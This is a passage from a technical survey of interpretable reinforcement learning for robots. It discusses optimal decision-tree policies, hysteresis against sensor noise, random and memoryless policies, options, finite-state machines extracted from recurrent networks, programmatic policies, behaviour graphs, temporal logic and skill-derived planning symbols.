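Across the 13 tasks, OMDT did better than VIPER on eight, equally well on three and worse on two. On the large Frozen Lake, the optimal policy often passes through the right side of the grid, and VIPER used leaves to copy it there. But a tree with eight leaves can't follow the whole route, so VIPER's tree never reached that side and had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves only for states that its own policy visits.

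Small trees were often sufficient. In a robot navigation task on a 5 × 5 × 5 grid, copying the optimal policy exactly took 68 tests, but OMDT found a tree that performed equally well with seven.

The main limitation is size, because the solver needs variables and constraints for every state and its running time can grow exponentially. The program for tic-tac-toe has 218,175 constraints. OMDT proved optimality on seven tasks, the largest of which was blackjack.

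*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by splitting the problem into rounds. It starts with an estimate of every state's value and searches for the tree that does best if those values are correct. It then recalculates the values for the new tree and repeats the search. Because the values are fixed during each search, each state adds a separate term to the total, so the program only has to branch on the choices that define the tree. The number of these choices doesn't grow with the number of states. To decide whether to discard a partly specified tree, the program quickly computes an upper bound by assigning each state its own best leaf.

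Xiong and colleagues call the tree found in each round optimal, meaning optimal for the current value estimates. They prove that the whole procedure converges to the optimum only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy, which a three-level tree often can't. In the experiments, each round ran for at most five minutes and kept the best tree found by then.

They tested nine tasks with 256 to 7,958 states and gave each method an hour. SPOT did better than OMDT on five tasks and worse on four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, equally well on one and worse on three. The most useful gain was on a network protocol with 4,093 states, where the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64. A reported gain of 506% on another task is much less impressive because the score rose only from 0.0005 to 0.003. On the largest task, every version scored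 close to zero.

For a robot, the designer would first have to divide the continuous state space into a finite number of boxes, each treated as one state. With ten intervals per feature, four features give 10,000 states, more than in any of these tests. LunarLander would have 4 million, from six features with ten intervals each and two yes-or-no features that record whether the legs touch the ground. The designer would also need the probability of moving from each box to every other box under every action, which nobody knows for a real robot. A simulator can supply estimates, but the tree is then optimal only for the simulator. Coarse boxes also introduce hidden state, because the next box depends on where the robot is within the current one.

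Methods that train trees directly on simulated runs, such as SYMPOL by Marton and colleagues, don't need a table of probabilities, but they can't prove that their trees are optimal. Vos and Verwer, who created OMDT, say in their later work on such a method that OMDT can't solve most reinforcement learning problems.

### Noise near a threshold

Sensor noise is a mild form of hidden state, since the reading doesn't reveal the exact state. It hardly matters far from a threshold, but close to one, a small error can select the wrong rule. If a robot is 0.05 metres to the left of a threshold and the sensor's error is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 metres, a quarter of the readings put the robot on the wrong side. The active rule can therefore keep changing even if the robot is standing still.

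de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, show that this can cause a crash. Their simulated vehicle moves forward at a constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. A DQN network learned to pass on the left if the vehicle's sideways position y is above zero and on the right if it is below. With noise of magnitude 0.1, the vehicle passed safely from starting positions of 0.15 and −0.15. From zero, it kept switching between left and right and drove into the obstacle. The controller was a neural network, so rules aren't the cause of the problem, but a rule set that copied the network faithfully would have the same fault.

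The remedy that de Priester and colleagues propose is hysteresis, which means that the threshold for leaving a rule differs from the threshold for entering it. Thermostats work this way, for example by turning the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. For the vehicle, the rules could be:

- While passing on the left, switch to the right only if the reading of y falls below −0.2.
- While passing on the right, switch to the left only if the reading rises above 0.2.

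With errors of at most 0.1, the first switch can happen only when the true position is below −0.1, and the second only when it is above 0.1, so noise alone can't make the vehicle switch back and forth. Both rules have to work between the thresholds, so de Priester and colleagues train a new policy for each of the two overlapping regions. They report that this made the controllers robust to the noise in both of their examples, which are very simple. The method requires a small amount of memory to record which rule the robot is following.

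Blending neighbouring rules, as fuzzy rules do, also prevents flicker, and it works well when the rules prescribe similar actions, such as slightly different torques. It fails when a vehicle must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because an equal mixture of the two is straight ahead. Any smooth policy without memory has this problem. If the vehicle ends up left of the obstacle from one starting position and right of it from another, and its path changes gradually in between, then some starting position leads straight into the obstacle. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) describes how a similar impossibility result for smooth controllers led engineers to develop controllers that switch. A sharp boundary between the two rules is therefore an advantage here, provided the rules include hysteresis.

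### Random policies

Fitting rules to a random teacher can produce the same dangerous average. Suppose that a teacher avoids an obstacle straight ahead by steering 0.5 to the left or 0.5 to the right with equal probability. If a rule outputs a fixed steering value a, with left as positive, its average squared error is

½(a − 0.5)² + ½(a + 0.5)² = a² + 0.25.

The error is lowest at a = 0, where it is 0.25, so regression produces a rule that drives straight into the obstacle. Always swerving left is safe but has twice the error, 0.5, so it counts as less faithful by this measure.

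Averaging is harmless if the teacher's actions cluster around a single value, as they do for many teachers in continuous tasks. For example, the policies that de Priester and colleagues used, which were trained with the common algorithm PPO, draw their actions from a bell curve around a mean. Averaging is risky when a teacher chooses between distinct actions, or when the recordings come from several human drivers with different habits. It can also be risky when the teacher never acts at random. The DQN above passes on the left or the right depending on y, so a single leaf that covered both sides of the boundary would average the two actions.

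One solution is to let rules output distributions, for example "if there is an obstacle ahead, steer 0.5 left with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0.5 right". *ORCAID* outputs single values, which the paper acknowledges can limit fidelity when the teacher is random. It proposes giving each motor a bell curve whose mean is a linear formula. This would capture variation around a mean but not the choice between swerving left and right. A bell curve fitted to the two steering values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 38% of its outputs lie within 0.25 of straight ahead.

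Separate distributions for each motor can also produce combinations of commands that the policy never uses. Suppose a two-wheeled robot turns left half the time, by driving the right wheel faster, and turns right the other half, by driving the left wheel faster. If a rule chooses each wheel's speed independently, both wheels get the same speed half the time, and the robot goes straight.

A rule with the correct action distribution can still fail if it draws a new action at every step. At 50 steps per second and a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, a robot that keeps moving in one direction travels 50 centimetres sideways in a second. If it chooses left or right afresh at each step, the movements mostly cancel out, and it typically ends up about 7 centimetres from where it started. The robot has to stick to its first choice, either by remembering it or because a different rule applies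 once it is slightly off-centre.

Fidelity is also misleading when the teacher acts randomly. If a teacher chooses left 80% of the time, a rule that always chooses left agrees with it 80% of the time. A perfect copy, which draws independently from the same probabilities, agrees only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. To recognise the better copy, the experimenter has to compare the probabilities instead of individual actions.

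The simplest alternative is to keep only the teacher's most likely action. For the swerve, this gives a safe and predictable rule, and in a fully observed task the best policy doesn't need randomness. But the reader no longer learns that both directions were equally good, and the rule includes no other action if someone is standing on the left. A leaf could instead list all acceptable actions without probabilities. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses decision trees for nondeterministic policies, which can allow several actions in one state.

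### Hidden state

A corridor has three cells, with a goal in the middle one. A robot starts in the left or the right cell with equal probability, and its sensors give the same reading in both. The rule "go right" reaches the goal in one step from the left cell, but from the right cell it drives the robot against the wall forever. "Go left" fails in the same way from the left cell. A robot that chooses its direction by a coin flip at every step has a probability of 1/2 of reaching the goal each time, so it takes two steps on average from either cell.

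| Policy | Steps from the left cell | Steps from the right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | never arrives |
| Flip a coin at every step | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Go right, then left if that didn't work | 1 | 2 |

The last policy is the best, averaging 1.5 steps, but it needs memory. The corridor illustrates a general result from 1994, cited in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), that the best policy without memory may have to be random and may still be worse than one that uses past observations.

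More data from the teacher doesn't help. Suppose the teacher receives its true position, perhaps because it learned in a simulator, while the surrogate receives only the sensor reading. The recordings then contain equal numbers of "left" and "right" for the same reading. If the surrogate goes right, DAgger collects many examples from the right cell, where the surrogate is stuck, and the teacher labels them all "left". The next surrogate therefore goes left and gets stuck in the other cell.

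Real robots face similar situations when two corridors look the same to the lidar, or when they can't observe a pedestrian's intentions or the weight of a load. One remedy is to track a belief, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state and summarises all past observations and actions (*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, 2023). In the corridor example, the belief starts at 50% for each cell. After the robot has tried to go right without reaching the goal, the belief is 100% for the right cell. A rule can then say "if the left cell is at least as likely as the right, go right; otherwise go left", which is readable and always works. But calculating beliefs requires a model of the task and becomes impractical when there are many states. Deep reinforcement learning usually uses a recurrent network instead, which learns its own summary of the past, according to *Reinformed Dreamer*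 (2026). The numbers in that summary have no names, so rules that tested them would be unreadable.

Researchers disagree about how often random policies are worth using. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) cites earlier studies in which random policies without memory were nearly optimal in many tasks, and warns that deterministic ones may perform poorly. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, one with hidden state.) In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) reply that more recent benchmark results cast doubt on how general this advantage is. They think the advantage depends on which states look alike, and they prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential.

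The policies of van Zuijlen and Antunes can prescribe a different action at each time step, so the robot can solve the corridor without random choices by going right on the first step and left on the second. This only works if the robot has a clock and everything happens on schedule. Finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Their method guarantees only a policy that no change at a single time step can improve.

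The corridor example proves that a random rule can be necessary, but not that such cases are common in robotics. A fixed rule would be enough if a single reading, such as a compass direction, differed between the two cells. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* proves that a limited amount of randomness is always enough for the best policy without memory, so a rule set might need random choices in only a few of its rules.

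### Small trees create their own hidden state

A small tree can have the same problem even if the robot's sensors reveal everything. All the states in a leaf get the same action, as if the robot couldn't tell them apart. If the robot in the corridor can sense its position but its tree has only one leaf, it is stuck again. One test on the position solves this, but a tree for a large task can't have a test for every such pair of states.

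Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning turns this into a formal problem with hidden state. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021), a network builds the tree by testing features whose exact values are hidden from it. At first, it receives only the information that every feature lies between 0 and 1. At each step, it can either test whether a feature is above a threshold, for a small penalty, or choose an action for the robot. A test narrows the feature's range. For example, if the second feature is 0.23, testing whether it is above 0.5 narrows its range to between 0 and 0.5. Choosing an action resets all the ranges. Each test the network makes becomes a test in the tree, and each action becomes a leaf.

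The network must base its choices only on the ranges. If it received the value 0.23 itself, it could make choices that no tree of its tests would reproduce. The true state is therefore hidden from the policy, although a second network that estimates returns may use it during training. The policy also can't use memory or randomness, because each node of an ordinary tree always contains the same test or action.

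*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) tested how well this works on seven tiny problems, each with 16 data points to sort into two classes by two features. In every problem, a tree with two levels of tests sorts all the points correctly. Each node has two possible tests, so there are only 128 such trees (2³ choices of tests times 2⁴ choices of answers), and a program could try them all. Even so, none of the deep reinforcement learning methods consistently found the best tree, mainly because of errors in the networks that represented the policy and estimated its returns.

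For classification, Kohler and colleagues avoided this problem by reformulating the task so that nothing is hidden, which allows exact methods to find the best tree. This doesn't carry over directly to robots, because a robot's actions determine which states it reaches, and therefore which states share a leaf, whereas a classifier's answers have no effect on which data point comes next.

This is another reason to extract rules from a teacher instead of training a tree from the start. The teacher can use the full state while it learns, and fitting the tree afterwards is ordinary supervised learning. But the finished tree must still assign the same action to every state in a leaf. Vos and Verwer note that even the best small tree can therefore do worse than a policy that acts at random, although this didn't happen in any of their 13 tasks.

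## Behaviour that lasts many steps

A policy that sends a robot 50 commands per second makes 3,000 decisions a minute, but people ask about longer stretches of behaviour, such as why the robot waited at the door. Rules for single steps can be perfectly accurate and still not answer that question. Topin and Veloso (2019) point out in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that explaining one decision by its input features doesn't explain a sequence of decisions.

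### A delivery robot in step rules

Suppose that a delivery robot drives ten metres to a doorway, waits there, and then crosses the busy corridor behind it. It has two features. One is the distance d to the doorway in metres, which is negative once the robot is through. The other is the gap g, the number of seconds until the next person reaches the robot's path. The first rule that holds gives the action:

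- If d is above 0.5, drive at 1 metre per second.
- If d is between 0.4 and 0.5 and g is below 4, stand still.
- Otherwise, drive at 1 metre per second.

If the robot waits for 20 seconds, it makes 500 decisions on the way to the door, 1,000 while waiting and 150 while crossing. The rules give the same reason for each of the 1,000 decisions to wait, "the gap was below 4 seconds", but not why the limit is 4. The crossing is 3 metres long and takes 3 seconds, so a 4-second gap leaves a margin of one second, but the rules don't group the last 150 decisions into a crossing.

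The rules also make the robot hesitate. If the next person is 4.05 seconds away, the robot starts to move, but after three steps the gap has shrunk to 3.99 seconds. The robot has moved only 6 centimetres, so the second rule applies again and stops it, whereas a person who had started to cross would have kept going.

### The three parts of an option

An option is a skill that can run for many steps. Formally, it consists of

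(I, π, β),

where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. If β is 0.001 in every state, the option lasts 1,000 steps on average, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second. For the delivery robot, β is always 0 or 1:

| Option | May start when | Policy | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | d is above 0.5 | drive to the door | d is 0.5 or less |
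| Wait | d is between 0 and 0.5 | stand still | g is at least 4 |
| Cross | d is between 0 and 0.5 and g is at least 4 | drive straight ahead | d is −2.5 or less |

The run now consists of three decisions instead of 1,650. The robot also no longer hesitates, because Cross checks the gap only at the start. But it won't react if someone suddenly runs toward it, unless the designer adds an emergency condition to β.

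Each part of an option needs different data. The policy is the easiest to extract, because single-step methods work if the experimenter uses only the steps when the option was running. The stopping condition is harder. In a 20-second wait, the option continues on 999 steps and stops on one. A rule that never stops the option therefore has a fidelity of 99.9%, but it leaves the robot standing at the door forever. The experimenter has to give the rare stopping steps more weight or score the rule by how far its stopping times are from the teacher's.

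Recordings show where the teacher started an option, but not every state in the option's start set. If the teacher always waited for gaps of six seconds or more, the recordings can't show whether four seconds would also be enough. To find out, someone has to try the option from other states in simulation.

### Where one skill ends and the next begins

All of these extractions start from a run that somebody has already divided into options. There are about 1.36 million ways to cut 1,650 steps into three consecutive pieces, and the robot's actions may give no reason to prefer one of them. If the robot brakes for one second before the door, those 50 steps could belong to Approach, to Wait, or to a separate fourth option. More recordings won't show which division is right, because the robot moves identically in each case.

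An algorithm that learns options by maximising the return gets no extra return for dividing the run as a person would. A single option that handles the whole delivery earns the same return as three, and so do options that pass control back and forth every few steps. Designers can add a penalty for switching, but this favours the single option. They can also reward skills that end in clearly different places, but then "drive to a spot three metres left of the door" earns as much reward as "drive to the door".

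Another approach starts with named conditions and learns the skills from them. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), each skill starts from states that meet a precondition, such as an empty hand, and must bring about a certain effect, such as the robot holding a stick. The moment the robot holds the stick then marks the boundary between skills. The method needs the named conditions in advance, but not the number of skills. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) tries to remove this requirement by first learning the symbols from demonstrations and then using them to learn the skills. In both cases, a person can read the conditions around a skill, but a neural network carries out the skill itself.

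### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can cope with hidden state, but their memory is not human-readable. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted such networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of memory states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next memory state for every pair of memory state and observation symbol. For the delivery robot, the ideal machine would have states for approaching, waiting and crossing, and a final state.

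The conversion has four steps:

1. The experimenter runs the trained network and records its memory and the features it computes from its input.
2. Two autoencoders learn to rebuild these recordings from short codes. Each number in a code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. The experimenter inserts the autoencoders into the original network, so that all memory and input must pass through the codes. If performance drops, more training on the original network's action probabilities can restore it.
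4. The program runs the new network and lists every code that occurs. Each memory code becomes a state and each input code an observation symbol. A standard algorithm then merges states that are interchangeable.

With 64 numbers per memory code, there are about 3 × 10^30 possible codes, but the network for Pong used fewer than 400.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on small artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. The method recovered this machine in 11 of 12 tests. In the other test, the converted network was 98% accurate, and its machine had 50 states instead of 10. Similarly, on a language-recognition task, a machine with 96% accuracy had 115 states, while one with 100% accuracy had four. Small copying errors can make a machine much larger, probably because each error prevents the algorithm from merging states that should be the same.

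They then converted networks for six Atari games, using four code sizes for each. The ranges in the table cover all four.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
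| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The machines showed how the networks used memory. The machine for Bowling has only one observation symbol, so the policy plays a fixed sequence of actions that ends in a loop, regardless of what is on the screen. In a three-state machine for Pong, the current symbol alone determines the next state, so the policy needs no memory.

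The loss in Breakout occurred only because the converted network never pressed the button needed to continue after clearing the first board. The autoencoders had reconstructed this situation poorly because it was rare in the recordings. A robot's transitions between skills are also rare compared with the steps within each skill, so the same error could occur there.

A machine with three states and ten symbols is small, but its symbols have no names. Koul and colleagues left interpreting the symbols and states to later work, and *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticises the method for this reason.

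### When the observations turn out not to matter

Danesh, Koul and colleagues found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) that merging a machine's states makes its meaning harder to recover. The algorithm merges states whenever this leaves the machine's actions unchanged, even if the situations look entirely different to a person. They therefore started from the unmerged machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by replacing a long chain of states without branches with a single arrow. The remaining states are the decision points, where the next step depends on the observation.

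They then tested whether each decision point was necessary. Their program removed one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score didn't fall by more than a set amount, the program left the branch out.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
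| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180 | 172 |
| MsPacman | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

No decision points remained in any of the seven Atari games tested, so the policies could ignore the screen and play a fixed sequence of actions without losing points. In Pong, the machine had chosen between several sequences at the start of each round, based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Any of the sequences would have won the point. A map of the pixels that influenced this choice highlighted the ball and the paddles, which would have convinced most people that the policy was following the game.

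This works because the experimenters used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always produce the same result. A delivery robot could learn something similar if pedestrians in its simulator always took 20 seconds to pass. Its network might count 1,000 steps instead of checking the gap. An experimenter could test this by forcing the machine to leave the waiting state after exactly 1,000 steps and varying the pedestrians' timing. If collisions increase, observing the gap matters.

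The results on CartPole and Acrobot are more encouraging for rule extraction. In CartPole, the pruned machine mostly switches between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right, and it leaves the left-pushing state when the pole's angular velocity passes a clear threshold. In Acrobot, one state applies torque in one direction until the second link can't rise further, and the other then applies it in the opposite direction.

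Danesh and colleagues describe LunarLander as more complex and more random. One machine extracted for it kept 184 decision points, and another, with larger observation codes, kept 230. The researchers could tell that height usually mattered most but couldn't summarise the strategy. Merging reduced the two machines to 41 and 19 states but also lowered their scores, the second from 205 to 147. The merging algorithm may fill in transitions that never occurred in the recordings, and a more random task is more likely to need them.

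In random versions of the Atari games, different runs passed through mostly different states, and the machines became too large to analyse. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method is inadequate or the networks store many fixed sequences and pick the one that best matches the situation. Robots are closer to these random versions, since no two of their runs are the same.

### Programs with modes

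Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, write the state machine as a program from the start. Each memory state, called a mode, sets the action with a formula or constant, and readable conditions determine when the program switches modes. A mode is similar to an option, since its entry conditions specify where it may start and its exit conditions specify when it stops.

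The main example is a car that has to leave a tight parking space between two other cars. The program controls the car's speed and steering angle.

| Mode | Speed | Steering | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | to mode 2 if the car in front is within 0.31; to mode 3 if x is at most −1.13 |
| 2: backward and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | to mode 1 if the car behind is within 0.33 |
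| 3: forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | end when the car's angle is at most 1.58 |

The car goes back and forth between modes 1 and 2 until it is far enough to the side, then straightens up. An angle of 1.58 radians is almost 90 degrees, the direction of the lane. Because the program can repeat the loop as often as needed, it also works in tighter spaces than those it was trained on.

The teacher is an optimiser with a known model of the car, not a neural network. For each starting position, it finds a fixed sequence of actions and durations that solves the task. The sequence is already divided into segments, so the remaining problem is to decide which segments belong to the same mode. With ten sequences of ten segments and four modes, there are 4^100 possible assignments. The learning method avoids trying them all by alternating between estimating the probability that each segment belongs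 to each mode and adjusting the modes to fit these probabilities. The optimiser then looks for new solutions that are good but also close to what the current program can do. Without this feedback, the teacher could find solutions that no small program can express.

Inala and colleagues tested six control tasks, with 1,000 runs per policy. In test conditions more extreme than those in training, their programs succeeded in every run on four tasks. In the other two, which involved flying a simulated quadcopter through obstacles, the programs sometimes crashed near the end of the course. Neural networks usually did well in training but failed in the test conditions, except on two tasks. This result calls for caution, because in the earlier comparison of racing programs by Rajabpour and colleagues, a different reward made the networks generalise much better.

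None of the programs needed more than four modes. Four modes have 12 possible switches between them, while ten modes have 90, and each switch needs its own condition. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) mentions this quadratic growth as an obstacle to more complex behaviour. The number of structures to search grows even faster, from 4,096 for four modes to about 10^27 for ten, because every switch can be present or absent.

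The researchers edited one of the programs by hand, which is the evidence that people can understand them. They increased the steering angle in mode 1 to its maximum and let the car come within 0.1 of its neighbours before changing direction. These changes improved the car's path. But the experiments assume that the car moves exactly as the model predicts. With the smaller gap, slippery ground or a delayed brake could make a real car hit its neighbour.

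*Program Machine Policy* (2023) replaces the constants in each mode with a short, readable program that can contain its own conditions and loops. This could make each mode more capable without adding more modes.

### Graphs of behaviour

A graph of behaviour summarises a policy without replacing it. Its nodes are groups of similar states, and its arrows show how often the agent moves from one group to another. Topin and Veloso built such graphs for deterministic policies. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to random policies and added descriptions in words.

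CAPS records fewer than 500 steps, including the teacher's action and its estimate of the future return at each one. To group the states, it adds artificial states spread evenly over the whole space and fits a decision tree that separates real states from artificial ones. Leaves with mostly real states become the groups. Cutting the tree at a lower level gives more groups, and the program chooses the level that minimises

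(error in the estimated returns) + (average uncertainty about the action in a group) + α × (number of groups),

where α sets how strongly it prefers small graphs. To label the groups, CAPS uses conditions that the user supplies, such as "the car is moving fast".

The error term compares the average value of a group with the discounted average value of the groups that follow it, but the printed formula leaves out the reward collected in between. If an agent earns 1 point per step forever and the discount factor is 0.99, every state is worth 100. A single group describes this perfectly, yet the formula gives a value of 99 and an error of 1. The error term also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes it 100 times as large but leaves the other two terms unchanged, so CAPS could choose a different graph for the same policy.

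In a user study, people identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% of the time with the next best method. Topin and Veloso's graphs, one of the two methods in the comparison, have nodes without descriptions, so much of the difference may come from CAPS's descriptions rather than from how it groups states. The study also did not test whether people understood the purpose of a longer stretch of behaviour.

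If the delivery robot took 50 steps per second, a recording of 500 steps would cover only ten seconds and could end just as the robot reaches the door. With a longer recording, the graph would show that at each step the robot has a 99.9% probability of staying in the waiting group and a 0.1% probability of starting to cross. A reader might conclude that it almost never crosses. It would be better to record one step per second or to label the node with the average waiting time.

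The probabilities also misrepresent how long the robot waits, because this kind of graph doesn't track how long the robot has already been in a group. If the graph gives the robot a 0.1% chance of leaving the waiting group at every step, it implies that about 5% of waits last less than a second, even if every real wait lasted between 15 and 25 seconds.

The labels can only contain conditions that the user supplies. If the user supplies "near the door" and "stopped" but not "someone is coming", CAPS will describe the waiting group as "near the door and stopped", which leaves out the reason for waiting. Other methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also use the conditions to form the groups, so all states that meet the same conditions share a node. A missing condition then merges situations that the policy treats differently. With these methods, ten yes-or-no conditions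 can produce up to 1,024 nodes.

A language model can also write the summary. In a large study, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), 75.5% of participants preferred such summaries to explanations based on demonstrations. Preference doesn't show that a summary is correct, but the researchers also report that experts' analyses agreed well with the summaries.

### Formulas about time

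Temporal logic describes whole runs instead of single states. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One formula for the delivery robot is

always (if at the door and g < 4, then stopped until g ≥ 4).

This is close to how a person would describe the wait, and it covers 1,000 decisions at once. However, the standard "until" requires the gap to eventually reach 4 seconds. If the corridor stays busy until the recording ends, the formula is false even though the robot behaved correctly. A weaker version of "until" allows the wait to go on forever.

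To fit a formula, a program can start from a template such as "the robot never starts to cross with a gap below c" and look for the best value of c. If the robot started three crossings, with gaps of 4.1, 4.6 and 5.3 seconds, then every c up to 4.1 fits, including zero, which would rule out no crossings. The program could choose the strictest value, 4.1, but a later crossing with a gap of 4.05 seconds would violate the formula.

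Runs by another robot can help rule out empty formulas. If a reckless robot started its crossings with gaps of 2.0, 3.1 and 4.8 seconds, any c above 2.0 and up to 4.1 separates the two robots. The true limit of 4 is in this range, but the data don't distinguish it from the other values. The explanation also depends on which robot is used for comparison. If the other robot were careful but slow, the best formula would be about speed rather than the gap.

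Many policies satisfy the same formula. For example, a robot that never leaves the door satisfies a formula that forbids crossing when the gap is too small. A fitted formula can therefore describe or check a policy, but controlling a robot still requires finding a policy that both satisfies the formula and completes the delivery.

### Symbols that follow from skills

None of these methods determines which conditions should be named. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez gave an answer in 2014 for agents that plan with skills. According to the summary in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015), the agent's skills determine the right symbols, and a new skill requires new ones.

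The argument starts from what a planner has to know. It must be able to tell whether the robot can carry out a sequence of skills. For two skills, this means checking that every state in which the first may end is a state in which the second may start:

effect(first skill) ⊆ precondition(second skill).

A skill's precondition is its start set I, and its effect is the set of states in which it can end. If these sets don't depend on what happened earlier, a plan of any length can be checked by confirming that each skill's effect set lies within the next skill's start set. Planning requires no other information about the world, so only these sets need symbols.

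For the delivery robot, Approach can end at the door with a gap of any length, but Cross needs a gap of at least 4 seconds to start. The plan "Approach, Cross" therefore fails the check. Wait can start wherever Approach ends, and Wait ends at the door with a gap of at least 4 seconds, so "Approach, Wait, Cross" passes. The robot waited at the door because Cross couldn't start yet, and Wait ends when Cross can start.

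The planner needs only two symbols here, "at the door" and "gap of at least 4 seconds". Wall colour affects no precondition or effect, so it needs no symbol. If the robot later learns to open doors, the planner will also need a symbol for whether the door is closed.

The simple check assumes that a skill's end states don't depend on where it started. This holds for Approach, which always ends at the door, but not for a skill such as "move one metre forward". *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* argues against relying on such assumptions. The symbols are also only as readable as the skills. An experimenter obtains them by recording the states in which each skill starts and ends, then fitting a classifier to those states. If the skill is "drive to a spot three metres left of the door", its effect is a set of positions that has no familiar name. *Learning High-Level Planning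 Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied this procedure to skills that a robot had learned on its own, and studied how the quality of the symbols depends on how well the procedure generalises from the recorded states.

Random effects break the yes-or-no check. If wheel slip can occasionally leave the robot outside the area where the next skill may start, the effect is no longer a subset of the precondition. The planner would then reject a plan that works 99.9% of the time. The three researchers turned to probabilistic planning in a 2015 paper, which *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) cites. With random effects, the planner needs probabilities in place of sets:

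P(second skill can start) = Σ P(first skill ends in s) × P(second skill can start in s),

where the sum runs over all states s. If Approach, Wait and Cross succeed with probabilities of 95%, 98% and 99%, the whole plan succeeds about 92% of the time. A plan with ten skills that each succeed 95% of the time works in only 60% of runs.

Multiplying averages like this can be wrong if the skills affect each other. Suppose that the robot ends up on the left or the right side of the doorway with equal probability and stays on that side. The next two skills always succeed on the left but succeed only 60% of the time on the right. Each has an average success rate of 80%, which suggests 64% for both. The true figure is

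½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6² = 68%.

The planner needs a symbol for the side of the doorway to get this right, even though neither skill strictly requires a particular side. Random effects can therefore add symbols that a reader must track.

### A readable level in robot navigation

*Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) adds a readable level to a neural navigation policy. One network compresses 90 lidar values into a short code, and a second turns the code into two numbers, one for safety and one for efficiency. A third network takes the code, the two numbers and information about the robot and its goal, and outputs the action. The middle level has a plain meaning, but the networks before and after it remain unreadable.

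Fuzzy rules with fixed parameters also convert the two numbers into weights for five parts of the reward, which concern speed, turning, progress toward the goal, heading and closeness to obstacles. The policy could therefore earn more reward by producing numbers that lead to the mildest penalties. Qin and Zhao prevent this by alternating between two training steps. They first hold the middle network fixed and train the others on the weighted reward. They then hold the others fixed and train the middle network only on whether the robot reaches its goal safely, quickly and by a short path.

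The robot trained in four increasingly crowded environments, one after another. After the last, its success rate in each environment was between 89% and 100%, averaged over five training runs. It also reached its targets in two real test areas.

The researchers examined four moments in one simulated run to support the claim that the middle level matches human reasoning. The table shows what they expected a person to do and what the policy produced.

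| Step | Situation | What a person would do, according to the paper | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far from the target, standing still | balance safety and efficiency | safety 0.46, efficiency 0.54 |
| 22 | turning near obstacles | turn, but carefully | shift toward safety; penalty weight for turning down from 0.68 to 0.35 |
| 61 | near the target, facing the wrong way | correct the heading and keep moving | shift toward efficiency |
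| 73 | almost there, obstacles close by | be careful | safety 0.76, efficiency 0.24 |

The paper mentions no participants, so the human reasoning in this comparison is the researchers' own. They also chose the run and the moments. They expected a clear preference at three of the moments, and coin flips would have matched all three one time in eight.

The reward weights add little to this evidence. Fixed rules calculate them from the two numbers, so the weights are always consistent with those numbers, even if the robot's behaviour isn't. The weights affect the robot's action only through past training. The display of active rules therefore shows how a safety value of 0.76 becomes a penalty weight, but not why the network produced 0.76 or why the robot then turned left.

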